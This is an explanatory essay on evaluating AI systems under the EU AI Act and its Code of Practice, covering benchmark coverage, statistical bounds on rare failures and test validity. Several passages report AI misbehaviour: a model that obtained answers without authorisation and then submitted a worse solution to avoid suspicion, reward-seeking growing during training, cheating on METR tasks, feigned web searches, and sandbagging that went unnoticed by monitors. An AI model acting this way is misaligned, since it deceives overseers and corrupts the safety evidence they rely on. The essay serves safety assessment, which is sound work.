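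The threshold also needs a basis. Human performance is a natural one, but dermatologists differ in how many melanomas they detect. The best might find 95 of the 100, and others fewer. The right comparison also depends on how the system will be used. Software that replaces a specialist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than the specialist, while a lower level might be enough for software that only assists a family doctor.

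| Rule for "appropriate" (invented) | Result for the system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 95% | 94.9% | Fail |
| Recall of at least 85% | 90% | Pass |
| Recall of at least 85% even at the low end of the confidence interval | 83% | Fail |
| Recall of at least 85% on light skin and on dark skin | 94% and 50% | Fail |
| Recall at least equal to the average dermatologist's 80% | 90% | Pass |
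| Recall at least equal to the best dermatologist's 95% | 90% | Fail |
| Lower penalty than the average dermatologist, with a missed melanoma equal to 20 false alarms | 700 against 600 | Fail |
| The same, with a missed melanoma equal to 50 false alarms | 1,000 against 1,200 | Pass |

Every row uses the same system and the same photographs. A reasonable person could defend any of these rules as a reading of "appropriate", except the first, which the useless program would pass. The Act requires the developer to list and justify its metrics but prescribes none, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the forthcoming European standard to deal mainly with procedure.

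This gives a lot of power to whoever picks the rule. Most developers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, although a melanoma detector would probably need an outside assessor because it is a medical device. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer who influences the choice of tests can make an assessment look favourable by leaving things out, without misreporting anything. The paper presents software for supervised testing whose report lists the tests the parties selected. An official can then see what nobody tested, but still needs to know enough to notice when a missing test matters.

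Melanoma is an easy case in one respect, because a laboratory can establish which moles were cancerous. When the same software group tested an Italian start-up's assistant for writing data-protection assessments, no data-protection specialist was available, so the testers had to assume which answers were correct. A developer setting a risk tier under the Code has an even harder task, because there is no collection of 100 confirmed AI-assisted catastrophes to compare a score with.

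### Two attempts at translating the Act

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to translate the whole AI Act into tests for language models. They started from its six ethical principles, derived technical requirements from the Act's articles, and matched these to other researchers' published benchmarks. They linked 18 requirements to 27 benchmarks, and ran up to 23 of the benchmarks on 12 models of the time, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama.

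Some tests match the legal requirement closely. The Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Guldimann and colleagues wrote 74 scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some of them deliberately misleading, and counted how often a model correctly denied being human. Other tests match much more loosely. For the duty to make a system's output interpretable, they measured whether a model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. This helps a user decide when to trust an answer, but doesn't explain how the model reached that answer.

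Several duties had no usable measurement:

- They found no adequate benchmark for explainability or for corrigibility, which in the Act concerns how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome.
- They concluded that the principle of human oversight imposes no technical requirement on a model by itself, because oversight depends on the system and organisation around it.
- They had a method for checking whether training data were suitable, but no access to the developers' data.
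- Every model scored a perfect 1 for protecting personal data, because the benchmark could not detect that any of them had memorised it.
- Every model scored 0 for traceability, because none came with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made.

The perfect privacy scores are the most misleading of these. A reader who saw only the scores would think the models were safe, but the test was too weak to find a problem.

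Guldimann and colleagues put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the results with equal weights, on the grounds that the Act does not rank its requirements. Even with equal weights, the same model answers can produce different rankings depending on which categories they averaged over. Yi-34B led Mixtral-8x7B by 0.75 to 0.74 when they averaged over the principles, but Mixtral led by 0.69 to 0.68 when they averaged over the technical requirements.

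The framework has no pass marks, and Guldimann and colleagues explain that they cannot judge compliance from its scores until someone sets concrete standards. They still concluded that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little about training. They also counted the missing watermarks as a failure to comply. They reached both conclusions by checking whether something exists, which requires no threshold.

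A later paper, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), relies far more on checks of that sort. It divides the duties for high-risk systems into 11 groups, splits these into 48 smaller requirements, and attaches 66 checks. Its tables list 53 controls, which concern procedures and documents, and 13 tests, which examine how a system behaves.

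Even the 13 tests include items that an assessor could tick off without looking at a score. For resistance to attacks, the assessor checks whether anyone has done adversarial testing, and for resilience, whether anyone has tested the system under extreme loads. A system that performed badly in both tests could still satisfy the wording.

The "Accuracy & Uncertainty" requirement has one check, which is whether the system's confidence scores match its performance (calibration). In the invented melanoma example, 1% of the moles were cancerous. A program that gave every mole a 1% chance of being melanoma would be perfectly calibrated on that test set but would not help any patient. A separate check, under technical documentation, requires the developer to compile evidence of performance and link it to the system's purpose, so an assessor would probably see other metrics too. No check sets a level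 that the metrics must reach.

Buscemi and colleagues tried out the scheme on software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Under performance, their table lists the detection rate, the delay under heavy traffic, robustness to noise, and calibration curves. It does not give a minimum detection rate for a lorry on a public road. They left this out deliberately because they wanted a scheme that would work in any industry, and a suitable rate for a lorry would be irrelevant to an exam-marking system. As a result, two assessors could use the same scheme, agree on every entry, and reach opposite conclusions.

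COMPL-AI covers the first four of the five decisions for language models but does not set a pass mark. The scheme for high-risk systems covers many more duties, but for most of them it only names the property or document to look for.

### What existing benchmarks cover

A developer following the Code needs evidence on specific dangerous capabilities and propensities. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of this evidence widely used benchmarks could supply. They gathered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested.

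More than 100,000 questions received the label for a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact). Only 31 concerned offensive cyber capabilities, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and five concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research, or whether models would collude with each other.

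A large number of questions did not guarantee good coverage either. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions across 57 subjects. The judge model labeled any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so these questions mainly measured knowledge. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, and correct answers to those don't show that a model follows its user's instructions.

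Prandi and colleagues checked the judge model against human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But if only 17 questions in the collection concern CBRN threats, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 such questions on average. The agreement therefore gives almost no information about whether the judge recognises them.

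Some of the judge's labels look wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The judge labeled 1,852 of them as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as testing hallucination, and 1,855 as testing unreliable performance. The counts are so close that it probably gave all three labels to almost the same questions, whether or not they had anything to do with harm.

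The MMLU count is also inflated. The study counts 115,700 questions, which is exactly the test set's 14,042 questions plus the 1,816 practice and 99,842 training questions distributed with it. Developers don't report scores on training questions, so about half of the collection would not be submitted as evidence. Removing these questions could only lower the counts for dangerous abilities, so the main finding would still hold.

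Prandi and colleagues used a list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, but the final Code has 14 and 10, which suggests that they worked from a draft.

The most serious problem is in the totals for the Code's four mandatory risks. Each total is the sum of the questions in several categories chosen as relevant to that risk. A question with two labels counts twice, and some of the categories are only distantly related to the risk.

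| Risk | Total in the study | Largest category in the total | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | Hallucination (104,640) | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 on offensive cyber |
| CBRN | 3,396 | Using capabilities harmfully (1,857) | 17 on CBRN |
| Loss of control | 844 | Misalignment with human intent (813) | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

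The last column shows that fewer than one question in 300 tests whether a model can manipulate anyone. This supports a less optimistic view than that of Prandi and colleagues, who describe manipulation as 88.2% covered and conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping.

Developers may still have evidence on these subjects, because Prandi and colleagues deliberately chose well-known public benchmarks and left out the specialised tests that companies run or commission. Their review of public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google lists 23 benchmarks. All five companies reported MMLU results, which have little bearing on most lines of the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that are relevant to the line on CBRN capabilities but are not among the six benchmarks in the count. The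 same two companies reported results on BBQ, a social bias benchmark that supplies 96% of the questions on discrimination.

For automated AI research, the count is zero partly because Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks as irrelevant to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on SWE-Bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. Fixing bugs is only part of a researcher's work, but SWE-Bench is closer to the Code's wording than anything in the six benchmarks. Nothing on the list of 23 was built to test whether models collude.

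Evidence on evading oversight tends to come from single episodes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites one from Anthropic's published safety report on Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would "look suspicious". This is direct evidence of deceptive behaviour, and far more informative than a multiple-choice question about deception. But a single episode doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, and it can't be used to compare the model with another company's.

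Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also hire outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, but note that this work is often confidential and isn't part of a standard system of public accountability. This is a fair complaint about comparability, but a developer with good confidential tests can still satisfy the Code, because the AI Office receives the Model Report whether or not the public does. The coverage study therefore supports only the conclusion that a developer relying on popular public benchmarks would have almost nothing to submit on three of the four mandatory risks, and little on the fourth. Separately, even a well-matched benchmark may not measure what its name suggests.

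### A finding with no obvious line

Safety researchers also produce results that no regulator asked for. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published a study of "reward-seeking". In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model learns the intended behaviour, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act identically, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

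The researchers separated reward-seeking from caring about what developers want by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model cares about what its developers want, it should act on their preferences even when it believes the grader rewards something else. The more its behaviour follows the grader's preferences, the more reward-seeking it is.

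Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They ran each condition about 300 times.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
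| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap between the two copies is more informative than either percentage alone. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, possibly because all of them mentioned honesty and so made the model more likely to take it into account. Comparing the two copies cancels out much of this effect.

The trend also appeared in the models' coding choices. In 14 coding evaluations, the researchers gave the grader and another party, such as users or developers, opposite preferences on trivial matters of style, for example whether to use double quotation marks. The models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training continued. When the documents gave opposite preferences to two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model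 gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

A developer would struggle to place such a result in a Model Report. The nearest entry in the Code's list of propensities is misalignment with human intent, which is relevant to the risk of losing control over a model. But Measure 4.1 defines risk tiers by capabilities, and reward-seeking is a propensity, so a model could be strongly reward-seeking without reaching any tier.

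The results also lack a pass mark, because Højmark and colleagues compare stages of training and do not propose a level at which a model would be unsafe. A gap of 78 points is worse than one of 16, but 16 may still be unacceptable. They also treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might show it in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. A threshold would therefore have to specify the tasks as well as the number. Because the saved versions had no safety training, their percentages do not describe a model that OpenAI released.

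The result matches the Code's requirements better where the Code compares models. A large rise in reward-seeking from one model to the next could disqualify the new model from "similarly safe or safer" status under Appendix 2.2, and the developer could show the rise without deciding how much reward-seeking is too much. Measuring the rise would require access to both models and permission to train copies of them, which outside evaluators seldom have.

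The finding also affects evidence for other line items. A reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests because it has inferred what they reward, and then behave differently where nobody is grading it. In a safety case, a high reward-seeking score would therefore be a defeater for claims based on the model's good behaviour in tests, even though no line item requires the developer to measure reward-seeking.

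## How much a clean test result can prove

Even a test that measures the right property can only rule out failure rates above a certain level. If a developer tests a model 1,000 times for a dangerous behaviour and never sees it, the model may be incapable of the behaviour or may show it only rarely. A model that shows it once in 5,000 attempts on average would still pass all 1,000 trials about 82% of the time.

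### The zero-failure bound

If a model fails on a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%, because a model with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. A single failure in those 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, and at that rate a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

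The formula assumes the trials are independent, but benchmark writers often produce a family of many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

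A clean result also depends on how many times the model answers each question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A clean result from one answer per question is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when thousands of people ask the same thing.

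The tester must also recognise every failure. If an automated grader misses half of them, the true bound is twice as high as the one the formula gives.

The assumption that the trials resemble real use is the hardest to meet. A clean run on one kind of prompt places no limit on how often the model fails on another kind. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the attack prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The attack prompts may still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

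*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. The researchers took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted the replies that showed misbehaviour. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have corrected.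 If a test with a million clean trials underestimated the failure rate by the same factor, the upper bound on that rate would be about 63 in a million instead of three in a million.

A failure rate estimated from randomly sampled prompts doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a model's protections. Ordinary users would almost never type it, and a test of a million typical prompts would probably miss it. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. For attacks, the useful measure is how much work it takes to find such a prompt, and the failure rate in ordinary use doesn't measure that.

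### The evidential ceiling

The probability that the model is safe depends on what the reviewer believed before the test as well as on the result, so the 95% bound does not mean the model is 95% likely to be safe. Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that may have an interest in how people judge safety tests, but the argument is simple enough to check by hand.

A reviewer is unsure whether a model's failure rate is p, which would be too high, or an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule updates the odds that the rate is too high:

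new odds = old odds × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n ≈ old odds × e^(−np(1 − r))

The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can change these odds within a fixed testing budget. A clean benchmark run reaches this ceiling when the tester uses the whole budget without seeing a failure. Rescoring or reformatting the results afterwards cannot raise it.

AdvBench, a popular test set, has 520 attack prompts. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a high failure rate or an acceptable rate half as large. If the high rate is 1%, a run with no failures lowers the probability that the model has the high rate from 50% to 7%. If the high rate is 0.1%, the same result lowers that probability only to 44%.

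| Failure rate | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts | Chance of a clean run on 2,100 prompts | Probability of this rate after 520 clean prompts, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to rule it out at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 44% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 49% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 49.9% | 299,572 |

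The same formula can be used to calculate how many prompts a regulator should require. If the regulator considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, the test must reduce those odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts without a failure for a failure rate of 1%, and about 92,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

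Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds of the high rate if that rate is below about one in 72,000. This figure depends on two debatable choices. Setting the acceptable rate to zero, instead of half the high one, would halve the number of prompts needed. The limit of 100,000 trials also looks low for automated tests, since Williams and colleagues generated replies to 100,000 public conversations for each of three models in a side experiment. A million trials would lower the smallest testable rate to about one in 720,000. With both changes, that rate would still be hundreds of times higher than one in a billion.

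When 520 prompts are used to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output, according to the paper. This result is surprising but less important than it sounds, because both outcomes favour the lower rate. A tester would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so even a single failure is reassuring. If the higher rate is below about one in 750 and the lower rate is half of it, a single failure counts against the model and is stronger evidence than a clean run.

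A skilled red team can provide much more evidence per trial. As an invented example, suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the team instead broke acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. A developer could measure how often the team breaks unsafe models by having it attack a model with a known weakness, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report this. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team tries, because each attempt builds on the last.

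The paper's audit of eight test suites compares only their number of prompts, because it assumes the same failure rates for every suite. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, and none is large enough to rule out one in 1,000. The eight include XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice quiz, neither of which measures harmful answers. The audit therefore shows what suites of these sizes could prove under ideal conditions, but not how well the suites work.

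### Comparing two scores

Regulators may also need to know whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one, as under the Code's reference-model rule. Making this comparison usually takes more data than bounding one model's failures.

Suppose a new model and an older one each score about 50%, on separate sets of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The variances add, so the standard error of the difference is 5 points, and the 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) is about 10 points. Equal scores are therefore compatible with the new model being almost 10 points more capable. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point takes about 19,000 questions for each model.

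Giving both models the same questions narrows the margin of error because some questions are hard for both and others easy for both. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If these make up a share d of the n questions and the scores are close, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(d/n). With 200 shared questions and disagreement on 10% of them, the margin falls from 10 points to 4.4. At the same rate of disagreement, a margin of one point takes about 3,800 questions. The gain disappears if the models' answers are unrelated, because they would then disagree on half the questions.

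Comparing rates of rare failures takes large samples too. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 separate prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. If a test that small finds no significant difference between two models, their failure rates could still differ by a factor of two.

Readers often can't tell how large a test result's margin of error is. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. A developer could calculate the interval from the counts it already has.

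### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers took over tasks such as flying aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that critical aircraft systems fail no more than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

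Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A clean run long enough for the 95% bound would take three times as long.

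Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the required testing enough. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair takes longer to find and improves reliability less. Engineers can fit a curve to the failure data and predict when the software will be reliable enough. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs and found that exposing the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling this out takes another long test run. The same is true when an AI developer retrains a model after finding a failure.

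Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is about 1.3 years. A developer can also run many copies of a language model at once, whereas doing the same with aircraft computers means building more hardware. But bounding the failure rate at one in a billion would still take 3 billion realistic prompts and a grader that reliably recognises failures.

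Combining tests with other evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the improvement is not enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate the necessary reliability this way. Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers developed the software.

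### A proposed certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate for AI. A regulator first sets the acceptable failure probability, which could be aviation's limit of one in a billion, and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer then estimates the failure rate without needing access to the model's internals.

Their example is a car's automatic braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The developer takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with glare or scratches on the lens. For each copy, the developer records how much confidence the system gives to the best wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the developer can use that distribution to calculate the chance that a score will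 cross the failure threshold, even if none has yet. The developer repeats this for many images and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, then gives a margin of error.

Assuming that scores follow a normal distribution would let this method go beyond the zero-failure bound, but a normal distribution reaches one in a billion only six standard deviations from its mean. A sample of a few thousand scores can look normal in the middle and contain nothing that far out. When testers introduce typing errors into a language model's inputs, the scores often fail the check for normality, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. They point out that in one such experiment the estimates stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the true failure rate. That is accurate enough for a failure rate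 of about 6%, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times one in a billion. They also suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores are normal, but the certificate would then cover the inputs that suit the method instead of the ones people use.

A small margin of error also requires a very large sample. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin t at confidence 1 − α requires ln(1/α)/(2t²) samples. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images. Counting failures instead would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is 500 million times fewer. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the number.

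The braking example contains no measurements. It also sets the limit per hour of driving, while the method estimates failures per altered image. If the car processed ten images a second and each was a separate chance to fail, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times lower than the hourly limit. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. The first stage of the proposal is still useful because it would supply the pass mark that the AI Act leaves out.

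### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request might have had a one-in-a-million chance of complying or a one-in-ten chance, and a tester can measure the difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

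A developer can forecast how likely a bad behaviour is in deployment without having seen it in testing. The developer estimates each test query's chance of producing the behaviour, takes the ten riskiest queries, and fits a line showing how the risk grows as queries become rarer. In this model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by a constant factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the probability is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

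Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mostly by measuring the probability of specific harmful sentences. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. In their broader tests of the worst query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The average error in those tests was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), although many of the probabilities were tiny. They made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and assumed that later queries would come from the same source and that attackers would not adapt to the model.

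More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models.

Extrapolating from test scores to rarer failures depends on two assumptions that can fail. The riskiest scores must continue along a straight line (on the transformed scale), and the test set must contain the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures later. If one prompt in a hundred million belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real prompts will include about 100. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts would not predict those failures. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point about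 conventional software, where failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress, so there may be no near misses to learn from.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained to lower its risk score may learn to do so without becoming safer.

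Importance sampling can measure a rare failure without extrapolating, at least for a given prompt. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples and generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly testing the original model. It requires access to the model's weights.

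An accurate figure for one prompt can still be a poor guide to similar prompts. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had a 5 × 10^−12 chance of giving a harmful answer. The riskiest of 25 rewordings raised that chance to 1.5 × 10^−3, about 300 million times higher. They predicted the worst risk among new prompts from a sample of 30% of their reworded questions. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "new" prompts were variants of questions already in the sample. Predicting the risk of such variants is easier than predicting how a model will respond to a kind of request nobody has tested.

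## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use

A large sample can show precisely how a model behaves in a test. A safety case also has to argue that the model will behave the same way in use, which the Code treats as a matter of external validity. That argument rests on five assumptions:

- The test measures the property it claims to measure.
- The testers drew out everything the model can do.
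- The test task is a good stand-in for the real harm.
- The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
- People use the same version that the testers examined.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers state and justify such assumptions, and should halt development when the justification is inadequate. They thought developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions. Each assumption has since failed in some tests or trials.

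### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the property it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

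These percentages are rough. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also covers published benchmarks of every kind, about 8% of which concern alignment, so it provides little evidence about the private tests developers run for dangerous capabilities.

About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format, and a model can know the answer but get the format wrong. On a test of dangerous knowledge, that mistake makes the model look safer than it is. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. They also recommend splitting broad properties into parts and measuring each one, since 61% of the definitions combined several abilities.

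Cheating can make a test score almost meaningless. The evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

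METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but a range of 11 to 270 hours is not enough to support that conclusion on its own. The obvious fix is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. The cheating is itself a finding, because a model that exploits loopholes in a test might do the same in real use.

Refusal rates also don't measure how much harmful material people receive. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of requests about violence and extremism and 85% of requests for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were much more common, so the formula gives about 9 answers per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1.5 for violence. (The paper prints 1.2 and 11.5, which do not follow from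 its formula.) Exposure can therefore differ sixfold between categories with similar refusal rates. Yu and colleagues also found that 81% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed test only for risks that researchers already understand well, so a good score on those is little evidence about unfamiliar failures.

### Elicitation

A developer that wants to argue that its model is incapable of causing harm has to show that its testers tried hard enough to get dangerous behaviour from it. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible for misuse, because a developer can give its testers advantages that criminals lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. If the testers still can't get dangerous help from the model, a member of the public with ordinary access probably can't either.

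The same reasoning doesn't work for harm that a model might cause on its own. To assess that risk, testers need to find the limit of the model's abilities, and the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that it would probably fail to notice if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The model was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it sandbags unprompted. But they mean that finding no sandbagging is only weak evidence that a low score is genuine.

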